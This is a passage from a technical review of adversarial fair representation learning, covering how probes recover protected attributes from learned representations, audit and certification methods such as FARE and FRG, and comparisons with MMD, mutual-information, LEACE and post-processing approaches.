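| Mentions, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 0.26 |
| Mentions, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 0.17 |
| Mentions, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 0.15 |

The training adversary's accuracy was within four percentage points of 50% in all four cases. Yet in the second case, a user could have built a rule on Z with a parity gap of 0.26. Adversarial training removed some information about race but little about gender or age.

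The probe had no more capacity or data than the adversary, so their results probably differ because the encoder kept changing to increase the adversary's error but stayed fixed while the probe trained. In the product game described earlier, the circling adversary does about as well as chance on average. But at almost any moment when a developer might stop training, the groups have different average values of Z, which a new classifier could learn to detect.

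Elazar and Goldberg also tested whether the encoder had overfit, hiding the attribute only in the tweets it had trained on. They trained probes on 90% of the training tweets and tested them on the other 10%. Accuracy was between 58.1% and 64.3%, so the attribute was still recoverable from the training tweets. On 166,000 tweets that the encoder had never processed, the probe for emojis and race reached 59.7%, which raises the test discrepancy from 0.12 to 0.19.

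Stronger adversaries helped only sometimes. Elazar and Goldberg tried hidden layers of up to 8,000 units, adversary weights from 0.5 to 5, and several adversaries at once. On the emoji task with race as the protected attribute, five adversaries lowered the probe's accuracy to 54.8%, but with ten the encoder could not learn its main task. When they changed the data so that one racial group dominated each emoji class, the probe recovered race more accurately with larger adversaries (63.8% to 69.4%) than with the standard one (60.6%). No setting worked best in every case, and none removed the attribute completely.

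### Leaks that depend on the sample

In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*, Barrett, Kementchedjhieva, Elazar and colleagues (2019) repeated the gender and age experiments. They trained probes on the original tweets and also tested them on text from other sources, including other Twitter samples, blogs and hotel reviews. After adversarial training, the probes were right about 53.7% of the time for gender and 53.5% for age on held-out original tweets. On the new collections, six of eight results were not significantly different from chance. The exceptions were age in blogs, at 55.1%, and gender in one Twitter sample, at 50.7%.

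The same thing happened without an adversary. The probe for age fell from 67.9% on the original collection to about 51% or less on the others, so most of what the probes had learned was specific to one sample. Barrett and colleagues conclude that the leak would not bias the model's decisions about new tweets, and that researchers should test for leaks on new samples and other kinds of text.

This weakens the gender and age results considerably, but it doesn't show that an owner can safely share Z. Barrett and colleagues tested whether an old probe works on new people. A company that wants to discriminate would train a new probe on its own customers, and the old probe's failure doesn't show that the new one would fail. Barrett and colleagues also didn't retest race, for which the leak was largest.

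Barrett and colleagues' way of splitting the data is worth copying, however, because their test set had no authors in common with the training data. The gender and age data contained up to 1,000 tweets per person, so a random split can put the same author in both sets. A probe may then recognize an author's habits and appear to have learned gender.

### Stronger probes on Adult

Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev (2021), in *Fair Normalizing Flows*, tested three adversarial methods on Adult, with sex as the protected attribute. For each method, they compared an adversary of the kind used in training with a stronger attacker. For LAFTR, the stronger attacker had three hidden layers of 200 units instead of one layer of 8. For the other two methods, they applied simple preprocessing to Z before training the attacker, an approach from *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information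 Estimation* (2021).

| Method | Accuracy on income | Training-type adversary | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Forgetting | 86.0% | 66.7% | 74.5% |
| MaxEnt-ARL | 85.9% | 50.0% | 85.2% |
| LAFTR | 86.1% | 72.1% | 84.6% |

The attack accuracies appear to give men and women equal weight, since always guessing "man" would otherwise score 67%. If so, the test discrepancy rises from 0.44 to 0.69 for LAFTR and from 0 to 0.70 for MaxEnt-ARL. An owner who tested MaxEnt-ARL only with the type of adversary used in training would have concluded that Z contained no information about sex.

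The table includes only one setting per method. LAFTR's own adversary still performed well above chance, so a larger adversarial weight might have hidden more of the protected attribute. The result is strong evidence that the training adversary understates the leak, but it doesn't show how well LAFTR could do with better tuning.

Preprocessing can matter because an encoder can shrink the difference between groups without removing it. Suppose Z is 0.001 for everyone in group 1 and −0.001 for everyone in group 0. An adversary with a weight of 1 on Z gives everyone a probability within 0.0003 of 0.5, so its loss is at chance level. Under plain gradient descent with a step size of 0.01, the weight grows by only about 0.000005 per step. Dividing Z by its standard deviation moves the groups to 1 and −1, which a probe can quickly learn to separate.

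Balunović and colleagues also built an example in which a representation can hide the group completely without losing any information about the label. Each person has two numbers. Group 0 clusters around (−3, 3) and (3, 3), and group 1 around (−3, −3) and (3, −3). The label is 1 when the two numbers have the same sign. Reversing both signs for everyone in group 1 gives the groups the same distribution, and the sign of the first number then determines the label. Over 100 random seeds, adversarial training rarely produced a representation that hid the group completely.

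### How to audit a representation

These experiments suggest the following audit:

1. Freeze the encoder and discard the training adversary.
2. Collect people with known A whom nobody used to train or choose the encoder, from the population in which users will apply Z. Divide them into three parts, with nobody in more than one.
3. Rescale each number in Z to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Train several kinds of probe on the first part, such as a logistic regression, a method based on decision trees and neural networks larger than the adversary. Give the two groups equal weight.
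4. Use the second part to tune the probes and pick the strongest.
5. On the third part, measure that probe's balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on each group. The test discrepancy is 2 × balanced accuracy − 1.
6. Add a margin for sampling error.

For equalized odds, the owner repeats steps 3 to 6 separately for people with Y = 1 and people with Y = 0. Balanced accuracy avoids the problem with LAFTR's own recovery test, in which unequal group sizes made the leak look small.

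A linear probe alone is not enough to show that the protected attribute can no longer be recovered. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) points out that nonlinear probes can recover attributes that linear removal methods hide from linear probes. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) reports that a suitable classifier can partly recover the attribute even from language models fine-tuned with an adversary.

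Two controls help the owner interpret a probe that fails. The first is to run the same probes on an encoder trained without an adversary. If they fail there too, their failure on Z is weak evidence that the attribute has been removed. Elazar and Goldberg's probes recovered race 84.7% of the time from a popular emoji-prediction encoder, so they could find race when it was easy to recover. The second control is to shuffle the attribute labels, as Barrett and colleagues did, and check that accuracy falls to 50%. A higher score would suggest a mistake in the audit.

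As an example of the last two steps, suppose the third part contains 2,000 people from each group. The probe answers "group 1" for 51.5% of group 1 and 48.5% of group 0. Its balanced accuracy is 51.5%, so the measured discrepancy is 0.03. To find the margin, the auditor pairs each person in group 1 with one in group 0. For each pair, the auditor scores the probe's two answers as 1 for "group 1" and 0 for "group 0", and subtracts the second from the first. Each difference is −1, 0 or 1, and their average is 0.03. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of m such differences is likely to be from its true value:

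margin = √(2 ln(2/δ) / m),

where δ is the accepted chance of error, divided equally between overestimates and underestimates. With δ = 0.10 and m = 2,000, the margin is about 0.055. The auditor can therefore say with 90% confidence that this probe's true discrepancy is at most 0.085.

Most of that limit comes from the margin, which shrinks slowly as the sample grows. The Adult test set contains about 5,400 women, enough for a margin of 0.033, but a margin of 0.01 would take about 60,000 pairs. Student's t-interval gives a margin of only 0.026 in the example. It assumes that the average is roughly normally distributed, which is reasonable with 2,000 pairs.

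The limit covers only the probe that the auditor tested. If another classifier could reach a discrepancy of 0.40 on the same Z, this calculation would not reveal it. Using the third part to choose the strongest probe would make the margin too small, which is why the choice belongs in step 4. An auditor who wants limits for five probes at once can divide δ by five, which raises the margin to 0.068.

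### Limits that cover every user

To bound how accurately any user of Z could recover the protected attribute, an auditor must know the best possible probe, which guesses the group in which each value of Z is more common. But a neural encoder usually gives almost everyone a different Z, so the auditor cannot count how common each value is in each group.

Balunović and colleagues avoid this problem by using normalizing flows, invertible networks whose output densities they can compute exactly. They train one flow for each group. Given the density of X in each group, they can calculate the density of Z and, from that, the best probe. On Adult, they calculated that no attacker could exceed 61.1% accuracy, and the attacker they trained reached 59.6%. Accuracy in predicting income was 84.4%, about 1.5 points lower than with the adversarial methods.

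That limit applies to the estimated density of X, because the true density is unknown. If the estimate is wrong, the true distance between the groups' representations can be larger than calculated, and Balunović and colleagues acknowledge that the size of this error often cannot be computed. Their attacker stayed below the limit, which is reassuring but is again a test of one attacker. The method also requires every new person's group in order to choose the right flow.

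*FARE* (Fairness with Restricted Encoders; Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2022) makes counting possible by restricting the encoder to a decision tree, which sorts people into a fixed number of cells and gives everyone in a cell the same Z. Its training procedure favors splits that separate people by label but keep the groups mixed.

Suppose a tree has three cells. The first group has 50% of its members in cell 1, 30% in cell 2 and 20% in cell 3, and the second group has 40%, 30% and 30%. The best probe predicts the first group in cell 1, the second group in cell 3, and either group in cell 2. Its balanced accuracy is half the sum of the larger share in each cell, (0.50 + 0.30 + 0.30) / 2 = 0.55, so no classifier on Z can have a parity gap above 0.10.

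These shares come from a sample, so FARE adds margins for the size of each group, the mix of groups in each cell and the share of people in each cell. Together, the margins give a limit that holds with 95% confidence. The limit requires no assumption about the shape of the data or the users' models, but the sample must come from the population where users will apply Z.

Using more cells preserves more information about each person but leaves fewer people in each cell, which loosens FARE's limit. In a cell of 10 people split evenly between the groups, a 95% interval for the first group's share runs from 19% to 81%. With 1,000 people, it runs from 47% to 53%. Unlike the earlier VC bound, FARE's limit does not loosen when users choose more flexible models.

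On the Heritage Health data, with age as the protected attribute, a classifier trained on one FARE representation had 79.3% accuracy and a parity gap of 0.262, against a certified limit of 0.391. Jovanović and colleagues then trained 24 other classifiers on the same representation, half of them to be as unfair as possible. All 24 had gaps below the limit, but several had larger gaps than the first classifier, including some trained only for accuracy.

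On the original tasks, FARE's best accuracy was at most 1.5 points below that of a classifier trained on the raw data. The loss was sometimes larger on new tasks. For one group of medical conditions, with parity gaps held to 0.20, FARE reached 67.4% accuracy and the normalizing flows 73.0%. The certified limits on the five new tasks at that setting were valid but loose, between 0.48 and 0.73, so a user with a different aim could still have had a very large parity gap.

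### A test that can reject the encoder

FARE calculates a limit for whatever encoder the owner has built. Luo and colleagues start from the opposite end. In their method, FRG (Fair Representation learning with high-confidence Guarantees), the owner chooses the largest acceptable parity gap, ε, and the acceptable chance of exceeding it, δ. FRG then works as follows:

1. Set aside part of the training data, 10% in their experiments, for the final test.
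2. Train an encoder on the rest, with a penalty when its estimated gap, including a margin, exceeds ε.
3. Freeze the encoder and train a separate adversary on its output.
4. Run the adversary on the data set aside, and use pairs of people from the two groups to calculate an upper limit on its discrepancy.
5. Release the encoder if the limit is at most ε. Otherwise, return "No Solution Found".

If the encoder fails, FRG doesn't try another one on the same test data. If a bank submitted ten unfair encoders, each with a 10% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one would pass is 65%.

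Step 4 repeats the calculation from the audit example but uses Student's t-interval instead of Hoeffding's inequality, which Luo and colleagues found too cautious for their data. The estimate in step 2 is probably too optimistic because the encoder trains repeatedly on the same people, so FRG doubles it.

Luo and colleagues compared FRG with LAFTR, FARE, the conditional method of Zhao and colleagues, and three methods that limit the mutual information between Z and A. The protected attribute was sex in the Adult and Health datasets and marital status, with five categories, in California census records. They trained each method on 20 randomly drawn training sets for each value of ε, with δ fixed at 0.1. On Adult and Health, ε ranged from 0.04 to 0.16.

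FRG kept the parity gap within ε in at least 90% of runs and returned an encoder in at least 90%. Each of the other methods either exceeded ε in at least 10% of runs or predicted less well than FRG. Luo and colleagues plot the failure rates but give no exact figures in the text. Models from LAFTR, the conditional method and two of the mutual-information methods met the limit on validation data but often exceeded it on test data. These failures were more frequent when the downstream task was to predict the protected attribute itself, especially for small ε. LAFTR also failed more often when users predicted a patient's age group instead of the label used in training.

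Twenty runs can reveal a method that fails often, but they test FRG's guarantee only weakly. A method that exceeded its limit 10% of the time would have about a 12% chance of showing no failures in 20 runs. FARE also stayed within the limits, but its certificates were often several times larger than ε, and its predictions tended to be worse than FRG's.

A strict limit can also leave nothing useful in Z. On Adult, with ε = 0.035 and δ = 0.01, FRG found no solution when it multiplied the estimate in step 2 by 1.5 or less. With a factor of 2, it always returned an encoder, but classifiers trained on its output had an area under the curve of only 0.59 for predicting income. With 2.25 or more, the encoders met the fairness requirement, but the area was 0.50, no better than chance.

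FRG's guarantee assumes that the adversary in step 3 is the best possible one, which the owner can't check. In practice, FRG approximates that adversary with a trained network. If the network misses a pattern that a user's model would find, the test can pass an encoder whose true gap is above ε. FRG improves on ordinary adversarial training because its adversary is trained on a frozen encoder and tested on new people. But its limit, like the audit's, applies only to the classifier that the owner managed to train.

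Luo and colleagues tried to remove the assumption by using an upper bound on mutual information, which limits the gap for every classifier. The bound was so loose that guaranteeing a gap below 0.20 on Adult meant pushing the actual gap almost to zero, and the representation then predicted income poorly. They judged this version impractical. FARE is therefore the better choice for an owner who needs a limit that holds even when users' models are unknown, if its certificate is small enough to be useful. FRG suits an owner who needs more accurate predictions and is willing to rely on a well-trained adversary.

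## Adversaries compared with other methods

FARE and FRG limit what a finished representation can reveal. A developer can also replace the adversary with a formula during training, or leave the training alone and correct the result afterwards. Two earlier examples help to compare these methods. In the matched-averages example, Z is (0.5, 0.5) for every woman, (1, 0) for half the men and (0, 1) for the other half. In the tiny-gap example, Z is 0.001 for everyone in one group and −0.001 for everyone in the other. In both, a suitable classifier can identify everyone's group.

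### Matching whole distributions

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares two groups by measuring how similar people are within each group and between the groups. Louizos, Swersky and colleagues (2015), in *The Variational Fair Autoencoder*, added it to the training loss as a penalty:

MMD = (average k within group 0) + (average k within group 1) − 2 × (average k between the groups),

where k(z, z′) = exp(−γ‖z − z′‖²). The kernel k is 1 for two people with the same Z and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by γ. With γ = 1, the matched-averages example gives 1 + 0.57 − 2 × 0.61 = 0.35, so the penalty detects a difference that a comparison of averages misses.

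With unlimited data, this MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical, in which case every classifier on Z satisfies demographic parity. A small positive value guarantees much less. In the tiny-gap example, MMD is 0.000008, although a cut-off at zero separates the groups perfectly. The Variational Fair Autoencoder (VFAE) partly avoids this problem by adding random noise to Z, which can hide tiny differences. As in LAFTR, its encoder and decoder both take A as input, so the owner needs every new person's group. The MMD penalty itself needs A only in training.

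Moyer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training*, argued that adversaries are unnecessary. They penalize an upper bound on I(Z; A), the mutual information between the representation and the protected attribute. Since their encoder uses only X, what Z reveals about A equals what Z reveals about X, minus what it reveals about X to someone who already knows A. The decoder, which receives A, provides an estimate of the part to subtract. The result is

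I(Z; A) ≤ I(Z; X) + R − H(X | A),

where R is the decoder's error, measured as a log-loss, in rebuilding X from Z and A. The last term, the uncertainty about X once A is known, depends only on the data, so training can ignore it. Training therefore compresses Z while keeping it useful to a decoder that knows A. Storing A in Z costs something under the compression term and gains nothing in reconstruction, so the encoder tends to drop it.

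An adversary instead gives a lower bound. If its log-loss is F, then I(Z; A) is at least H(A) − F. With equal groups and a loss of 0.65, Z must carry at least 0.693 − 0.65 = 0.043 nats of information about the group, but it could carry far more. *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation* calls this a fundamental problem, because the bound can be arbitrarily loose when the adversary is restricted. In the matched-averages example, a linear adversary does no better than chance, so its bound is 0, while the true value is 0.693, the maximum.

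The upper bound is a sounder training target, but it does not certify a model, because H(X | A) is usually unknown. Guaranteeing a small parity gap through mutual information also requires I(Z; A) to be very small. For groups of equal size, Pinsker's inequality limits the parity gap of every classifier on Z to √(2 × I(Z; A)), so a guaranteed gap of at most 0.10 needs I(Z; A) to be at most 0.005, less than 1% of its maximum. This helps explain why Luo and colleagues found a guarantee based on mutual information impractical.

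### A critic instead of a classifier

In *Learning Fair Representations via an Adversarial Framework*, Feng, Yang and colleagues (2019) kept a second network but trained it as a critic, which gives each person an unbounded score and learns to make the two groups' average scores as different as possible. If the score can change by at most K for each unit of distance in Z, the largest difference the critic can reach, divided by K, is the Wasserstein distance. This is the average distance that people would have to move to turn one group's distribution into the other's. In the matched-averages example, the Wasserstein distance is 0.71.

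Feng and colleagues prove that if a user's score also changes by at most K per unit,

difference in average scores ≤ K × Wasserstein distance.

This guarantee covers smooth scores but not yes-or-no decisions, which jump at the cut-off. In the tiny-gap example, the distance is 0.002, so the average scores of a user with K = 1 can differ by at most 0.002. If the user first multiplies Z by 1,000, K with respect to the original Z becomes 1,000 and the bound becomes 2, which is too large to guarantee anything.

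The critic in the experiments was also linear, with its weights clipped to a fixed range. A linear critic can compare only the groups' averages, so its distance estimate would be 0 in the matched-averages example. The method prevents every classifier from beating random guessing only when the real Wasserstein distance is zero, although Feng and colleagues write that it does so automatically. When in use, the encoder needs A only if the owner includes it among the inputs.

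### Comparing only the averages

Google researchers used a simpler penalty. Beutel, Chen and colleagues, in *Putting Fairness Principles into Practice*, a paper from 2019, added the absolute correlation between the model's score and A to the prediction loss:

L = prediction error + λ × |corr(Ŷ, A)|.

They computed the correlation only on examples with one label, so the penalty targeted one of the two error rates in equalized odds. (Their printed formula multiplies the sum of the scores' deviations from their mean by the sum of A's deviations, and both sums are always zero. A correlation instead sums the product of each person's two deviations.) The penalty requires A for some training examples but not when the model is used.

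For two groups, zero correlation between score and group means equal average scores, which does not guarantee equal approval rates. Suppose everyone in the second group scores 0.50, while 90% of the first group scores 0.45 and the rest 0.95. Both averages are 0.50, but a cut-off of 0.48 approves the whole second group and only 10% of the first. An adversary that takes the score as input and can learn a nonlinear rule would detect this difference.

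*LEACE* (2023) equalizes averages in a finished representation, without any training by gradient descent. The name stands for least-squares concept erasure. The paper proves that no linear predictor of A can beat a constant guess if and only if both groups have the same average Z. It then derives the smallest change to Z, in mean squared distance, that achieves this:

r(z) = z − W⁺PW(z − average z).

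Here W rescales and rotates Z so that its numbers are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and W⁺ reverses that step. P keeps only the direction along which the rescaled Z correlates with A, and the formula subtracts that part. Suppose Z has two numbers, each with mean 0 and variance 1 and with a correlation of 0.5, and only the first differs on average between the groups. LEACE replaces the first number with half of the second, which is the best linear estimate of the first from the second.

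Because of the rescaling, LEACE gives everyone the same Z in the tiny-gap example. But it leaves the matched-averages example unchanged, since the averages already agree, so a nonlinear probe can still identify everyone's group. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) adds that even a linear score can still rank one group above the other. In the example with scores of 0.45, 0.50 and 0.95, a random member of the second group outranks a random member of the first 90% of the time, although the averages match. The owner needs A to compute W and P, but not to apply them to new people.

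### Adjusting decisions after training

Hardt and colleagues leave the model unchanged and adjust its decisions. For a yes-or-no model and two groups, they choose two probabilities for each group, the probability of approving someone the model would approve and the probability of approving someone it would refuse. The error rates are linear in these four probabilities, so a linear program can find the values that satisfy equalized odds with the smallest loss.

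In the loan example, the bank that approves 36 people in the first group and 19 in the second has a true positive rate of 0.75 in both groups, but its false positive rates are 0.10 and 0.05. If both kinds of error count equally, the best adjustment that equalizes these rates leaves the first group unchanged. In the second group, the bank approves 98.2% of the people the model would approve and 5.4% of those it would refuse. On average, the bank then lends to 23 people in that group, which raises the group's false positive rate to 0.10 and keeps its true positive rate at 0.75. The bank makes four more mistakes on average, all in the second group.

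This method gives exact equalized odds on the population whose error rates the bank used, but only for the adjusted decision, and it leaves Z unchanged. It also requires knowing each new applicant's group. Where the bank has that information, there is a theoretical reason to prefer this method. Hardt and colleagues prove that if the original score is the best possible one, adjusting it afterwards gives the best classifier that satisfies equalized odds. An adversary could do better only because real scores are not the best possible.

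| Method | What it equalizes | Whose gap it limits | Needs A in use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary on Z | Whatever the adversary can detect | Every classifier, if the adversary is the best possible | Only if A is an input |
| MMD | Whole distribution of Z | Every classifier, if MMD is exactly zero | Yes in VFAE, otherwise no |
| Mutual information bound | Whole distribution of Z | Every classifier, but the limit includes an unknown constant | No |
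| Wasserstein critic | Whole distribution of Z, or only averages with a linear critic | Average scores of smooth classifiers | Only if A is an input |
| Correlation penalty | Average score | No decision rule | No |
| LEACE | Average Z | Average scores of linear classifiers | No |
| Adjusted decisions | Error rates of one decision | The adjusted decision | Yes |

Most of the training penalties can also target equalized odds if the developer computes them separately for each label, as in the conditional alignment of Zhao and colleagues.

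### What happened when researchers compared them

Moyer and colleagues compared their own method with VFAE and an adversarial method by Xie and colleagues, training all three on Adult. They then trained new networks to predict sex from each finished representation. The last column below, calculated from the accuracies, gives the smallest test discrepancy that could produce them, given that 32.5% of the test group are women.

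| Method | Accuracy on income | New network's accuracy on sex | Smallest possible test discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information bound | 84.2% | 77.6% | 0.31 |
| VFAE | 84.2% | 88.2% | 0.64 |
| Adversary | 83.1% | 88.8% | 0.66 |
| Always guessing the larger class | 75.2% | 67.5% | 0 |

Their method hid sex much better without losing accuracy, and it remained better against probes ranging from logistic regression to networks with three hidden layers. But a discrepancy of at least 0.31 is still large, so a hostile user could discriminate heavily with any of these representations.

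The result for the adversary depends partly on how well the experimenters trained it. Moyer and colleagues could not reproduce the low leakage that Xie and colleagues reported. In their runs, the encoder and adversary got stuck at a point where the adversary predicted sex badly but a newly trained one predicted it easily. An earlier draft of their paper showed even worse representations for this method because training had not converged. They also could not reproduce VFAE's published result with a strong probe, though they could with logistic regression. They acknowledge that they may have accidentally built a stronger adversary than Xie and colleagues did, and they do not claim that adversaries are always worse. Their table has one setting per method and does not report variation between runs, so it shows that this adversary failed but not that a well-tuned one would.

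Louizos and colleagues also compared VFAE's MMD penalty with an adversary in domain adaptation, predicting sentiment across categories of Amazon reviews. VFAE was more accurate than the domain-adversarial network of Ganin and colleagues on 9 of 12 pairs of categories, by 1 to 6 percentage points, and at most 0.7 points less accurate on the others. Louizos and colleagues took the adversarial network's results from the earlier paper instead of rerunning the network, so differences in tuning could explain part of the gap.

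The Google comparison is the most useful for a developer with one decision to make, because it used a real product. The model estimates whether an item breaks a product policy, and the service acts against items that score above a cut-off. At first, the service acted against acceptable items from one group of users at 5.3 times the rate for everyone else. The group had more items near the cut-off, so the researchers then compared items that human reviewers had rated similarly. They averaged the results of ten training runs.

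| Model | Ratio of wrongful actions |
|---|---|
| Linear model | 2.62 |
| Neural network | 1.44 |
| Neural network with an adversary | 1.04 |
| Neural network with the correlation penalty | 1.05 |

Switching from a linear model to a neural network removed almost three quarters of the excess, before any fairness term was added. The adversary and the penalty then removed nearly all the rest. The researchers preferred the penalty because the adversary was sometimes unstable and hard to train, which is a problem for a team that has to retrain a model regularly. They withheld absolute error rates as sensitive and gave no figures for overall accuracy, so it is unknown how much accuracy each method loses. For a second group, a neural network with a penalty for each group reached a ratio of 1.11, but the service wrongly acted against that group's items no less often than before.

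Feng and colleagues gave no detailed figures for the adversarial methods of Edwards and Storkey and of Madras and colleagues, citing their unstable performance. They reported that on Adult, with three-layer networks, the training adversaries could not predict the protected attribute, but a new classifier of the same design usually could. Moyer and colleagues found the same problem, as did Elazar and Goldberg on tweets. The researchers who trained new classifiers therefore agree that this is the main weakness of adversaries, but they give much less evidence about which alternative is best. In Luo and colleagues' tests, for example, two methods based on mutual information also often exceeded their parity limits on new data.

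The choice of dataset matters as much as tuning. On the German credit data, which covers only 1,000 people, Moyer and colleagues found the three methods roughly equivalent. On the health data that Louizos and colleagues used, 15% of patients went to hospital, and every classifier seemed to predict "no" for everyone, so comparing their accuracy is meaningless. On data from 205,835 users of a Chinese lending platform, Feng and colleagues found that deleting gender gave predictions as fair as any their method or LFR produced, although the groups' features still differed. On Adult, by contrast, they found that deleting gender left a clear gap. A developer who tested only on the lending data would conclude that no method was needed.

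The choice of measure can reverse a ranking of methods. On Adult, Louizos and colleagues found that LFR had the highest accuracy and the smallest parity gap, but a random forest, a probe made of many decision trees, could recover the protected attribute from LFR's representation. VFAE did better on that test. With race as the protected attribute, Feng and colleagues' method narrowed the range of average predicted scores across five groups from 0.153–0.261 to 0.237–0.240, but the F1 score, which combines precision and the true positive rate, fell from 0.64 to 0.42.

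### When an adversary is worth the trouble

A bank that makes one decision, knows each applicant's group and may lawfully use it should start by adjusting the decisions. This requires no retraining, and the bank can check the result directly. If the bank can't use the group, a correlation penalty is the easier first step, since it adds one term and no second network. The bank should then measure the gap at the cut-offs it will use. If a gap remains there, an adversary on the score becomes worth trying, because it can detect differences beyond the average.

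An owner who shares Z needs more than equal group averages. LEACE takes little compute and is an option when the encoder already exists and users will build only linear models, although the decisions those models make still need checking. For other users, the owner can try an adversary, MMD or the mutual information bound, and should audit all of them with the same new probes. None of these methods gives a certified limit like FARE's.

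### Where developers still use adversaries

Recent work often combines an adversary with a simple penalty. In *Personalized Pricing in Social Networks with Individual and Group Fairness Considerations*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a network to set a price for each customer from that customer's features and friendships. They excluded gender from the inputs, since regulations typically forbid using protected attributes directly, and trained an adversary to predict gender from the last hidden layer. They also penalized the difference between men's and women's average prices, because adversarial training might not converge, which could put a retailer in breach of the law.

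They used real profiles and friendships from Pokec, a Slovak social network, but simulated how customers respond to prices. The allowed gap in average prices was 0.5. These are the results for users in two provinces, averaged over five runs:

| Training | Profit, first province | Price gap, first province | Profit, second province | Price gap, second province |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary and penalty | 10.85 | 0.16 | 10.92 | 0.14 |
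| Penalty only | 10.85 | 0.34 | 10.93 | 0.25 |
| Adversary only | 10.81 | 3.41 | 10.89 | 1.03 |
| Neither | 11.08 | 5.80 | 11.04 | 1.65 |

The penalty alone met the limit in both provinces, while the adversary alone met it in neither. Adding the adversary to the penalty reduced the gap further with almost no loss of profit, but in the second province the improvement was only about 1.4 standard errors. This test favors the penalty because it measures exactly what the penalty minimizes. The adversary was meant to make the whole distribution of prices independent of gender, which Chen and colleagues did not measure. In their tests, a policy trained on only 30% of the customers also exceeded the limit on the updated network.

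*FairITR*, the treatment-assignment method from November 2026, likewise adds a penalty to its adversary, in this case on the covariance between A and the network's output. The paper measures treatment disparity, which is the total variation distance between the two groups' shares of each treatment. It compares the method with FairPol, which learns a fair representation and then the treatment rule. The figures are averages over ten random splits of the data.

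| Data | Protected attribute | FairITR | FairPol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,735 critically ill patients | Private insurance or not | 0.012 | 0.026 |
| 64,000 customers in an email campaign | Bought women's merchandise or not | 0.048 | 0.031 |
| 19,435 stroke patients | Treated in a richer country or not | 0.037 | 0.058 |

The expected outcomes of the treatments were about the same under FairITR and FairPol. Each difference in disparity is less than 1.5 times its standard error, so the results do not clearly distinguish the two methods. FairPol also trains its representation with an adversary, so this comparison is between training in one stage and training in two. On the email and stroke data, removing either the adversary or the penalty from FairITR increased the disparity, and removing both increased it most. On the email data, a heavier penalty steadily reduced the disparity, to about 0.02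 at the largest weight, with some loss in outcomes. But the adversary helped most at a weight of 0.05, and larger weights generally made the disparity worse.

FairITR's adversary is a linear classifier, although the paper's proof of fairness assumes the best possible classifier. By the theorem in *LEACE*, a linear adversary that does no better than chance shows only that the two groups have the same average hidden-layer activations. A developer who needs only equal averages could apply LEACE to the layer and avoid the instability of adversarial training. Making the layer independent of group, as in the proof, would require a stronger adversary.
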